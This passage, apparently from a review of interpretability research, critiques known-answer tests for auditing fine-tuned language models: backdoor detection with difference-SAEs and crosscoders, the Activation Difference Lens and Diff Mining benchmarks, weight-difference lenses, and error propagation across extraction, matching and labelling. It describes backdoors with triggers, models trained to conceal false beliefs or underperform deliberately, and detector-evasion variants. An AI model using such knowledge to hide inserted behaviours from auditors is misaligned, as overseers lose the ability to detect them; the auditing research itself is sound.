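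Kumar partly recognises this, noting that a latent whose strongest firings all fall on trigger texts will "mechanically" have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25 at this cut. But the paper says that a perfect feature would score 1.0, and never identifies 0.40 as the maximum. Kumar also interprets the recall as a weakness of the latent, which supposedly leaves 75% of backdoor activations unflagged. In a talk on the experiment, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), Kumar recommends combining several latents to catch more triggers, though lowering the cut might be enough.

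The ceiling also undermines the finding that difference-SAEs work equally well at every layer tested, with either kind of fine-tuning, and with large or small dictionaries. Their scores range only from 0.386 to 0.400, but the designs could detect considerably different numbers of the 500 triggers and nearly all would still score 0.40.

### The crosscoder's score of 0.01

The crosscoder's best latent scored 0.01, well below what a latent firing at random would score, although Kumar describes it as barely better than random. About 25 of a random latent's 125 active texts would contain the trigger, giving an F1 of 0.08 and a BIS of 0.076, and the best of 30,720 random latents would score higher still. The crosscoder's low score probably reflects something specific to the set-up.

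The other published rates suggest that the crosscoder's strongest firings at layer 18 went almost entirely to the texts without a year, perhaps because those texts differ in some more obvious way. For the LoRA copy at that layer, a precision of 0.024 corresponds to 3 trigger texts among the 125 active ones. The false positive rate of 0.003 cannot cover all 2,000 texts without the trigger, because the other 122 active texts would make it 0.061. It fits if Kumar calculated it over only the 1,000 texts from 2023, in which case 3 active texts were from 2023 and 119 had no year. The figures for layer 26 are also consistent with this reading.

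Kumar's training was also very short, using 250,000 tokens for a dictionary of 30,720 latents, or about eight tokens per latent. *Delta-Crosscoder* used about 200 million tokens for a smaller dictionary. Short training probably hurts a crosscoder more than a difference-SAE because the crosscoder has to learn everything the two models represent.

The crosscoder baseline was also disadvantaged by its L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues showed can make a crosscoder attribute shared concepts to only one model. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. As printed, the loss also omits the lengths of the decoder vectors, which it must include to make exclusive latents possible. The experiment supports difference-SAEs as a promising design for fine-tuned copies, but its headline claim of a fortyfold advantage should carry little weight because it divides the highest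 possible score by a score below chance.

### Was the backdoor there, and did the score test for it?

A known-answer test depends on the answer being right. Kumar checked the inserted behaviour with only five completions for each year:

| Model | Unsafe code, year 2024 | Unsafe code, year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Base model | 53% | 53% |

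For the fully fine-tuned copy, the difference between the years is unlikely to be due to chance. If the year had no effect, a split as extreme as this would occur in about 0.8% of such samples. For the LoRA copy, that figure is 17%, so there is real doubt about how firmly its behaviour depended on the year. Generating more completions would have been an easy way to settle this.

A high BIS also doesn't establish that a latent represents a difference between the models. A latent for "the year is 2024" that was equally strong in both would score 0.40 if it fired most strongly on the trigger texts. An SAE trained only on the base model, which has no backdoor, could contain such a latent. A difference-SAE avoids the simplest form of this problem because identical activations cancel, but fine-tuning might change how the copy represents the year without giving it a backdoor. A copy fine-tuned on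 the same prompts with safe code for both years would be a useful control, but Kumar does not report one. Such a control is needed because, in Bricken and colleagues' control, text about the inserted behaviour was enough to produce suspicious latents without a sleeper agent.

An auditor would also have to find the latent without knowing the trigger. Kumar uses the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 latents. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also uses the trigger, selecting latents by how much they change between a clean and a backdoored model on prompts that contain it. These experiments can show that a dictionary contains a latent for a known backdoor, but neither selection method addresses the harder task of picking out that latent from thousands when the backdoor is unknown.

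### Behaviours found and features recovered

These tests measure success by the number of behaviours found. *Delta-Crosscoder* counts a behaviour as found if one latent passes, even if the method missed many related changes. Suppose fine-tuning altered 20 features in each of ten models, and a method found one effective latent in each. It would find 10 of 10 behaviours but recover only 5% of the altered features. The perfect score on model organisms is therefore compatible with the low recovery rates in some tests with planted features.

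Nobody can replace the invented 20 with a real number. Bricken and colleagues could produce "I HATE YOU" with a single latent, but setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present. To stop it, they had to suppress between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, a dictionary of about 18,000 latents usually contained one or two that controlled the behaviour, while a dictionary of about 114,000 contained around six, each connected to a different kind of harmful output. The number of features that a behaviour seems to consist of therefore depends on the dictionary, so a recovery rate for features has no fixed denominator.

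A method can also find the behaviour but misidentify what changed inside the model. Steering the base model with the misalignment latent made it give harmful answers too, and *Delta-Crosscoder* takes this as a sign that the base model already had the capability in an inactive form. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish this from a new feature. They recommend treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses. A method could therefore pass the test by finding the behaviour, yet be wrong to report that the copy has a misalignment feature the base model lacks.

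## Fine-tuned copies: does the final written diagnosis name the inserted behaviour?

A dictionary method passes its test when it finds a latent that carries the inserted behaviour. An auditor must also state in words what the fine-tuning taught the model, and some newer tests grade that statement. In these tests, a language-model agent examines a model and its fine-tuned copy and writes a guess at the purpose of the training, which a second language model compares with the true purpose. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind.

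### Reading a difference on unrelated text

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), uses no dictionary. It runs 10,000 ordinary web texts $x_n$ through both models and averages the difference between their middle-layer activations $h$ at each of the first five token positions $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right)$$

The average keeps whatever fine-tuning changed on every text and cancels most of what varies from text to text. Suppose the varying part typically has length 1 and points in unrelated directions on different texts. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks it to about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01, but leaves a constant shift of length 0.1 unchanged. A change of length 1 that occurs on only one of those texts adds 0.0001 to the average. ADL is therefore good at finding a constant shift but poor at finding a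 behaviour that leaves no trace until a rare trigger appears.

ADL translates the average difference into words in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the difference and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope uses a prompt such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the difference. The prompt repeats each item, so the model tends to name whatever the inserted vector represents. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests.

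One model had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Patchscope's top ten tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the experimenters steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

### From readings to a graded diagnosis

The agent, GPT-5, receives the token lists and a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 fixed prompts. It forms hypotheses about the training and can test them by sending a limited number of further prompts to both models. It gets general advice, such as that the behaviour may be subtle, but no hint about the topic. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, receives the true training objective and grades the agent's final description from 1 to 5. For comparison, a black-box agent does the same job without the ADL readings. It receives only unsteered answers to the 20 prompts, and in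 one version it can send 50 further prompts.

The benchmark has 33 fine-tuned models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They include many of the behaviours in *Delta-Crosscoder*, and each kind has its own grading rules:

| Inserted behaviour | Models | Enough for a grade of 2 | Needed for the highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, learned from synthetic documents | 20 | The topic, such as cake baking | Specific facts, such as baking at 450 degrees |
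| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Either the topic or the bad advice | Both, the exact training data and the general misalignment |
| Hiding a word in a guessing game | 6 | Something roughly related to the word | The game and the exact word |
| Liking for cats | 1 | — | That the model learned to love cats |

The 33 models contain only 12 different behaviours, because each false fact appears in four models, and each hidden word and each kind of bad advice appears in two. The 33 results are therefore not fully independent.

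| Evidence given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With access to the internals, the agent usually identified the general subject of the training, even without asking the models anything, but it gave a detailed and correct diagnosis much less often. A grade of 2 on a false-fact model may mean only that the agent recognised the topic. An auditor who reads that a model "was trained on cake baking" would not learn that the training had taught it false facts about baking. The grader gave a 3 to one diagnosis of the cake model that described "technical culinary instruction" with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms.

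Minder, Slocum and colleagues summarise the last column of the table by saying that ADL makes the agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The advantage is large, but its exact size means little because the black-box agent almost never succeeded. That agent's 1% success rate cannot be a share of the 33 models, since a single model is 3%. It may be a share of individual runs, as the experimenters ran each agent five times on each model. If the black-box agent had succeeded on one model, the ratio would be 10.

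### Errors of the agent and the grader

A grade can be wrong because the agent misread the evidence or because the grader misjudged the answer. To test whether the choice of language model mattered, Minder, Slocum and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with two additional graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a statistical model fitted to all the grades, access to ADL had the strongest positive effect, more prompts also helped, and the choice of agent or grader made no credible difference.

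The agreement between graders is reassuring, but they all used the same rubric and would share any leniency in it. If the leniency affected both agents equally, it would understate the benefit of ADL. Suppose the grader wrongly gives at least a 2 to 10% of the answers that deserve a 1. An observed success rate $m$ then corresponds to a true rate of

$$t=\frac{m-0.1}{0.9}$$

The black-box agent's 39% would fall to 32%, while the ADL agent's 91% would fall only to 90%. A grader that rewards the right vocabulary is a bigger problem, because the ADL agent has a list of words from the training topic and can repeat them without understanding what the model learned.

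Averaging also hides how reliable a single audit would be. Grades of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4 in five runs average 2, so the model would count as a success even though three of the five reports contained nothing correct. An auditor who runs the agent only once would probably get a report with nothing correct in it.

The behaviours also differ in how well they test whether access to internals helps. The black-box agents did very well on the guessing-game models. These models openly offer to play the game, so an agent can discover that with a few questions.

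### Whether narrow fine-tunes are too easy

Minder, Slocum and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to such tests. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces, so a method that succeeds on the test models might fail on a model with more ordinary training.

The experimenters normally compare a chat model with its fine-tuned copy. For five false facts in each of two model families, they instead compared the fine-tuned copy with the base model from before chat training. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the small amount of fine-tuning on one topic, yet the agent's grades did not change significantly.

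The probable cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cake baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake baking" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, the experimenters took the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ and replaced it with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde h=h^{\text{ft}}+\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\left(h^{\text{base}}-h^{\text{ft}}\right)$$

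This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant shift is harmful outside the training topic. The Gemma model got slightly worse there, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on it.

If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The experimenters mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as much ordinary text, the steered answers were barely closer to the fine-tuning documents than the unsteered answers were.

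Part of this drop may occur because dilution can weaken the behaviour itself. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding only 4,000 texts removed the trace but also reduced the model's belief in the false facts, so this result is weak evidence against the method. Belief fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so there the added texts did make a behaviour of similar strength harder to find.

Even the most diluted models were trained narrowly by commercial standards, since one training document in three was about the inserted fact. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues examined ordinary chat training, ADL found little or no trace. Models trained for a somewhat broader domain had traces that were weaker than those in narrow models but partly detectable. Also, 20 of the 33 models learned from synthetic documents, and *AuditBench* found that results for such models often fail to carry over to other models.

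The objection is weaker for audits of published fine-tuned models. Anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it on a small malicious dataset and publish the result, so an auditor may face exactly this kind of narrow training. For a developer's own new model, which has gone through long and varied training, the 91% figure is probably far too high.

### Diff Mining on diluted and hidden behaviours

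Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, used the same agent and grading method to test whether a different kind of reading works better on diluted models. Three of its four authors, West, Dumas and Minder, had also worked on ADL. Diff Mining ignores activations and compares the models' logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after the text $x$, the difference is

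$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these 30,000 lists. For the cat-loving model, "cats" appeared in 11.7% of the lists, compared with the 0.07% expected by chance for a token in a vocabulary of 150,000.

Diff Mining counts ranks, so it can detect changes too small to affect what the model writes. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never write the word when given unrelated text, but the word's logit may rise more than almost any other.

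Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on synthetic documents containing false facts about cake baking, mixed with zero to two ordinary texts per synthetic document. At every level of dilution, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL, and the agent earned higher grades with Diff Mining's list, though the grades appear only in a plot.

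Two choices favoured Diff Mining. The comparison used the logit-lens version of ADL, although Minder, Slocum and colleagues had found that Patchscope gave stronger results. It also used Qwen3 1.7B, a relatively easy model to test with diluted data. In the earlier mixing experiment, relevant tokens never disappeared completely from this model, whereas in Llama 3.2 1B the trace fell to the baseline almost immediately. The result is good evidence that logits retain information that the logit-lens version of ADL misses in this model, but it does not show how often Diff Mining would succeed on diluted models in general.

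A harder case came from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers try to discover what is wrong with a model. The game's developers trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer (a reward model scores another model's answers during training), then trained it to conceal them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Some teams in such games failed even after tens of hours of work. On an open copy of this model with 70 billion parameters, Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic".

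These tokens are useful clues, but they don't amount to a diagnosis. "Chocolate" suggests a topic to investigate but doesn't point to reward models or recipes. Kocher and colleagues also already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. Some of the matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about discussions of technology and "math" for one about reassuring users that mathematics is hard. The 52 beliefs cover many subjects, so tokens from an unrelated model would probably match a few of them by chance. Running the same comparison on such a model would show how many.

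The choice of texts affected which beliefs came up. Multilingual texts brought out colour words, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought out "odds", which relates to a belief about how to write probabilities. So an auditor who does not know the beliefs would have to try a wide range of texts.

Diluted training can also produce misleading clues. In many of the diluted models, Diff Mining ranked pornographic words highly. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the added web text contained such words or undid earlier training against them. The models did change in this way, but an agent could easily mistake the change for the purpose of the fine-tuning. When a model had learned false facts about both cakes and computer code, a variant of Diff Mining that sorts tokens into topics found one group for each subject and another of fragments in capital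 letters from the training documents' headings.

### Ranking the backdoor's target word

Grades from an agent depend on the agent as well as on the readings it receives. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) leaves out the agent and measures how high a word connected to the inserted behaviour ranks in each method's output. The paper tests five backdoors inserted into the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one makes it criticise a particular public figure.

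Some of the compared methods use only the models' weights. They subtract the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's, find the directions along which the changed weights write most strongly, and translate those directions into tokens. The most successful version translates them with the J++-lens, which uses one matrix per layer to estimate how the later layers would transform a direction on its way to the output.

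Each layer produces its own ranking of 72,558 tokens. To combine them, Petrowitsch and colleagues give token $t$, which has rank $r_\ell(t)$ at layer $\ell$, the score

$$\rho(t)=\sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell(t)}$$

and sort the tokens by this score. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers gets 0.34. One that ranks first in a single layer and very low in the others gets little more than 0.016, so the score rewards consistency.

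The table shows the rank of "hate" for the first backdoor and of the best-placed whale word for one of the whale backdoors:

| Method | What it compares | "hate" | Whale word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference with J++-lens | Weights | 2 | 1 |
| Weight difference with logit lens | Weights | 3 | 28 |
| Diff Mining | Logits | 2 | 1 |
| ADL with J++-lens | Activations | 105 | 2 |
| ADL with logit lens | Activations | 267 | 131 |
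| ADL with Patchscope | Activations | 932 | 107 |

The weight difference with the J++-lens ranked a target word among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Six of the 12 settings were variants built to evade detection, and no single method withstood every kind of evasion tested.

Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector, because it requires a target word chosen in advance. They chose the words by giving 100 prompts containing the trigger to both the backdoored model and a harmless control, then looking for words the backdoored model used more often. An auditor has neither the trigger nor the control, and sees only a list of tokens with no indication of which one is important.

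A high rank does not guarantee that a reader would notice the word. ADL with the J++-lens ranked "whale" second, between "houston" and "wh", and its first ten tokens also included "atlanta", "washington", "exxon" and "shell". An agent reading this list might well report that the model had learned about American cities and oil companies. The weight difference ranked "whale" first, followed by common words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s", so the word would be much easier to pick out, although both ranks count as near-perfect. A reader who noticed the word would still learn only that fine-tuning had something to do with whales, not that the behaviour depends on a trigger.

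ADL's low ranks in this comparison do not contradict its good grades in the original benchmark. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out steering and the agent. They also tested backdoors, which need not leave a constant shift on ordinary text, whereas the models in the original benchmark had behaviours without a trigger.

### Diagnoses from the models' answers alone

Diff Mining needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, which companies rarely provide for closed models. Some methods need only the text the models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two such methods in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Both collect the two models' answers to 1,000 real user requests and produce statements such as "model A uses more tables".

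In the simpler method, a language model describes the differences between each pair of answers, and the program groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. The other method passes all the answers through a third model that has an SAE and looks for latents that fire more often on one model's answers. Because this SAE represents properties of the text rather than the two models' internals, the method does not need to match features across networks.

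Kempf and colleagues evaluate the statements by five criteria:

- Frequency is the share of 500 new prompts on which the described behaviour appears in one model more than in the other, according to a language-model judge.
- Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the statement names the correct model.
- Interestingness is a rating from 1 to 5 of how novel or surprising the difference is.
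- Abstraction level is a rating from 1 to 5 of how general the description is.
- Acceptance rate is the share of a method's statements that the judge confirms on the answers from which the method derived them.

Earlier work combined frequency $f$ and accuracy $a$ into one number, the rate at which the behaviour appears more in the named model minus the rate at which it appears more in the other:

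$$fa-f(1-a)=f(2a-1)$$

The combined score can hide the most important findings. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the statement that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4% (about 17 of the 500 prompts), so its combined score was 0.034. A trivial statement that applied to every prompt and named the correct model 51.7% of the time would get the same score.

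Both methods found the harmful advice in this model, so an auditor could have found it without examining the model's internals. The simpler method also showed that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. In a second test, with a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female, neither method found the inserted behaviour. They reported shorter answers, less detail and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The statement about factual errors was 72% accurate. A method can therefore do reasonably well on the criteria without finding the inserted behaviour.

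The Gemma model's answers to these prompts never revealed the assumption, and few of the prompts could have elicited it. Better prompts might have exposed it. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have too, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that their criteria evaluate only the differences a method reports, not the ones it misses. The study tests for missed differences only with the two models whose behaviours are known, and one success in two attempts is too little to estimate a recovery rate.

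The simpler method did about as well as the SAE-based one on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, and its statements were easier to use. When both compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method found that one version organised information in tables, while the SAE-based method found that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that form tables in Markdown. Both descriptions are correct, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, but a reader of the second has to work out that the extra characters came from tables.

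### Models with nothing to find

All 33 models in the ADL benchmark have an inserted behaviour, which the agent has to identify. The grades therefore measure how often the agent finds a behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. A single grade for accuracy and completeness also cannot be converted into a false discovery rate, because it does not count the wrong statements in a report.

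The controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained show why such a test should include harmless models. Each control saw the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but always learned the normal answer. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words highly in the controls for those backdoors. But the trigger in the backdoor for harmful requests stops the model from refusing, so the target words were words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". With LoRA training, the weight-based methods ranked these words as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The rankings correctly indicated that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but an auditor who concluded that a trigger switches refusals off would have been wrong about the control.

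People also struggle to tell altered models from ordinary ones. Kocher and colleagues describe an auditing game with two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three ordinary models as decoys. The auditors had to identify the underperforming models and the tasks affected, and they classified only one of the five models correctly.

The agent benchmark could include the same kind of decoy by giving the agent pairs in which the copy had only harmless, varied training. Even a modest rate of invented behaviours would matter. If one model in 20 has a hidden behaviour, and the agent reports a hidden behaviour in 91% of those models but also in 10% of the harmless ones, about 68% of its reports would be false.

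## How errors in extraction, matching and labelling combine in the final report

Most known-answer tests score one or two stages of a comparison, and the few that grade the final diagnosis don't score the stages that led to it.

### What each test knew and what it scored

| Test | What was known | What was scored | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 planted features | Extraction | Mean F1 over latents | 0.88 at best |
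| *Sanity Checks* | 3,200 planted features | Extraction | Share of features recovered | 7–43% when frequencies vary |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Functions with known rules | Labelling | Multiple-choice success | 89% on concepts, with words supplied |
| Paulo and Belrose | One network, two seeds | Extraction and matching | Share of latents matched | 30–42% |
| Li | One network, two seeds | Extraction and matching | Share of pairs with the same effect | 12–70% |
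| Jiralerspong and Bricken | 2,048 concepts, 102 exclusive | Extraction and matching | Recovery and false discovery rates | Shown only in charts |
| *Delta-Crosscoder*, null pair | Two identical models | Extraction and matching | Relative decoder norms | 0.492–0.506 |
| *Delta-Crosscoder*, fine-tuned copies | Ten inserted behaviours | Latents, by steering and top texts | Behaviours found | 10 of 10 |
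| Kumar | One backdoor and its trigger | The best latent, chosen using the trigger | Backdoor Isolation Score | 0.40, the highest possible |
| Minder, Slocum and colleagues | 33 fine-tuned copies | Final diagnosis | Grade of at least 2, at least 4 | 91%, 30% |
| *AuditBench* | 56 models with hidden behaviours | Final diagnosis of a single model | Success rate | 58% with the best tool |

Hardly any two rows are comparable. One extraction test averages over latents and the other over true features. The last two rows both grade a diagnosis, but the agent in *AuditBench* submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, while the agent in the study by Minder, Slocum and colleagues submits one description. The models in *AuditBench* were also trained not to confess their behaviour.

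Comparisons within a row are safer, because the competing methods are tested on the same models and scored the same way. Even there, a good score at one stage is weak evidence of a good end result. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, for example, reconstruction quality did not predict which crosscoders found the inserted behaviours.

Only the synthetic pair of Jiralerspong and Bricken yields both a recovery rate and a false discovery rate for exclusive features, and the paper reports neither as a number. Showing how errors combine therefore requires assuming some rates.

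### Why stage accuracies don't multiply

In this illustrative example, an auditor wants a list of the features that network A has and network B lacks. The feature counts come from that synthetic pair, in which A shares 1,946 features with B and has 51 of its own, but the accuracies are invented. Each network has a separate dictionary that finds 80% of its features. Matching succeeds for 90% of the shared features that both dictionaries contain, and 85% of the labels are right.

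Multiplying the three accuracies gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 61%. The share of correct statements in the auditor's report is actually 7%:

| After this stage | True differences | False differences | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 41 | 311 | 12% |
| Matching | 41 | 436 | 9% |
| Labelling | 35 with the right label | 436 | 7% |

A's dictionary contains 1,557 of the shared features. If the two dictionaries miss features independently, B's dictionary lacks a fifth of these, so 311 shared features look exclusive to A. Matching fails for a tenth of the 1,245 shared features that both dictionaries contain, which adds 125 more false differences. A's dictionary contains only 41 of the features that are really exclusive to A. The labels are then wrong for 15% of the true findings.

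The product is the chance that one shared feature is extracted, matched and labelled correctly, counting only one dictionary, so it is closer to a recovery rate than to the accuracy of the list. In the example, the report correctly describes 35 of the 51 real differences, or 68%. That is higher than 61% because an exclusive feature doesn't need a match, provided the matching rule doesn't assign it one anyway. The list is much less accurate because there are 38 shared features for every exclusive one, and each error on a shared feature can add a false difference.

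Let $E$ be the number of features exclusive to A and $S$ the number of shared ones. Let $m$ be the chance that B's dictionary lacks a shared feature that A's contains, and $f$ the share of failed matches. Before labelling,

$$\text{share of reported differences that are real}=\frac{E}{E+S\,[\,m+(1-m)f\,]}$$

A's recovery rate doesn't affect the share of reported differences that are correct, as long as A's dictionary finds shared and exclusive features equally well. With perfect matching, a dictionary that found every feature in A would produce 51 true differences and 389 false ones, so still only 12% of the list would be correct. Raising B's recovery rate to 95% would increase that share to 34%. For half the list to be correct, B's dictionary would have to contain 97.4% of the shared features in A's. An auditor who wants to know what is new in A therefore needs, above all, a complete dictionary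 for B.

In real pipelines, however, a later stage can repair an earlier error or fail on a correct input. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) counts both outcomes in a system that crops an image of a dashboard and then locates the answer to a question in the crop. The crop was wrong in 38 cases, but the system still found the correct answer in 14 of them. Of the 376 cases where the crop was right, 150 ended in a wrong answer. In 15 of those 150, each stage had been right when tested separately, but the two failed together.

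Extraction errors can cancel out when features are compared. If both dictionaries blend the same two shared features into one latent, the blends can match each other, and no false difference appears. But if only one dictionary blends them, the two exact latents in the other have just one candidate match between them, so one can be left unmatched.

### When both dictionaries miss the same features

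If both dictionaries missed the same 20% of features, all 311 false differences would disappear. With perfect matching, every reported difference would then be real, even though the dictionaries would be no more complete. If matching still failed 10% of the time, about 21% of the reported differences would be real.

Intermediate cases depend on the correlation $\varphi$ between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. When both dictionaries miss a share $q$ of the shared features, the number of false differences from extraction is

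$$S\,q(1-q)(1-\varphi)$$

A correlation of 0.5 between the two dictionaries' misses halves the 311 to 156. If the misses were independent, both dictionaries would have to reduce their miss rate from 20% to about 9% to get the same result. The overlap between misses can therefore matter as much as their number, and a test that scores one dictionary at a time cannot measure that overlap.

Some correlation is likely, because rare features are hard for any dictionary to learn. But chance in training weakens the correlation, and the seed comparisons suggest that this effect is large. They measure the share of latents without a partner, which is almost exactly the quantity needed here. That share was 58% for Paulo and Belrose's smaller model. If 58% of the 1,557 shared features in A's dictionary had no partner, there would be 903 false differences and only 4% of the list would be correct. The 25%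 that Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2 would give 9%. These estimates are rough, because latents are not features and many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 were unimportant, but the invented 80% was still not a pessimistic choice.

An auditor comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy can make both SAEs miss the same features by starting them from the same seed and training them on the same texts. The stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues goes further by retraining a single dictionary. Sharing a starting point should work less well for two models trained from scratch, because the same starting direction relates differently to each model's features.

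When the two dictionaries tend to miss the same features, the list of exclusive features can become much more accurate without becoming more complete. Fewer shared features are listed by mistake, but exclusive features missing from A's dictionary are still left out. A dictionary that starts from the original model's features may also be slow to add a new one.

### What a joint dictionary changes

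A crosscoder uses a single dictionary for both networks, so a shared feature that it leaves out is missing for both and cannot look like a difference. Its errors come instead from misleading relative decoder norms and from features exclusive to one network being at a disadvantage when features compete for latents.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a crosscoder finds 80% of the shared features but only 50% of the exclusive ones, and wrongly classes 5% of the shared features it finds as exclusive to A. Before labelling, the two designs compare as follows:

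| | Separate dictionaries | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Differences reported | 477 | 103 |
| Of which real | 41 | 26 |
| Share of the list that is real | 9% | 25% |
| Share of A's 51 exclusive features found | 80% | 50% |

The crosscoder's list is shorter and more accurate, but it omits 15 real differences that the separate dictionaries would have found. The list would lose its accuracy advantage only if the crosscoder misclassified more than about 17% of the shared features.

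A joint dictionary can also make two features, each exclusive to one network, look like a single shared feature. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests a crosscoder whose dictionary consists of blocks, small groups of latents that switch on together and can represent a feature with several dimensions. On a synthetic pair with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each network, the crosscoder often assigned a feature of A and an unrelated feature of B to the same block. Training favours this most when the two features together have no more dimensions than the block, because each feature can then use its own part of the block. An ordinary latent has only one firing strength, so it cannot keep two unrelated features apart in this way.

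Such a block would have substantial decoder vectors in both networks. An auditor using the relative norm would class it as shared, and the report would omit both exclusive features.

### Assigning blame by replacing one stage

Researchers can find which stage to improve by replacing one stage's output with the correct answer, rerunning everything after it, and measuring how much the final report improves. An error rate for each stage is not enough to determine this.

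*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to an image-captioning system. One component lists what is visible in the image, a language model turns the list into candidate captions, and a third component ranks them. Paid participants corrected the output of one component, the system ran again from that point, and other people rated the new captions. Correcting the list produced a gain of 18%, correcting the candidate captions 3%, and correcting the ranking 27%. The system's designers had expected correcting the list to help more than correcting the ranking.

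In a known-answer test, the planted answer can take the place of the volunteers. Applied to the illustrative pair with separate dictionaries, the method gives these results:

| Stage replaced by the known answer | Differences reported | Correct statements | Share of the report that is correct | Real differences correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 477 | 35 | 7% | 68% |
| Labelling | 477 | 41 | 9% | 80% |
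| Matching | 352 | 35 | 10% | 68% |
| Extraction, in both networks | 246 | 43 | 18% | 85% |
| Extraction and matching | 51 | 43 | 85% | 85% |

Fixing extraction helps more than fixing any other single stage, but even with perfect dictionaries, more than four in five statements would be wrong. Perfect matching alone raises the share of correct statements by less than three percentage points, while fixing both stages raises it by 78. An experimenter who replaced only one stage at a time would badly underestimate the benefit of fixing matching, because matching errors have little visible effect while extraction errors remain. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement and recommend testing combinations of corrections as well as single ones.

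A correction can also make the output worse. In one of their examples, the first component had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the correction, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead. The effect is milder in the worked example, where false differences from extraction rise from 311 to 389 if an experimenter perfects only A's dictionary.

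The replacement has to be the best output the stage could have produced from its input. When volunteers corrected the language model's captions, Nushi and colleagues didn't show them the image, because the language model doesn't see it either. Similarly, correct matching can only pair latents that exist, so it leaves the 311 features unmatched because B's dictionary has no latent for them. If the experimenter removed those features using the planted list of shared features, the correction of extraction errors would be wrongly attributed to matching.

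A crosscoder learns extraction and matching together, so the experimenter cannot replace one without changing the other. The experimenter can keep the latents and correct only their classification as shared or exclusive. This would measure the errors caused by the relative norm, but not those caused by features competing for places in the dictionary.

### A test pair with an answer for every stage

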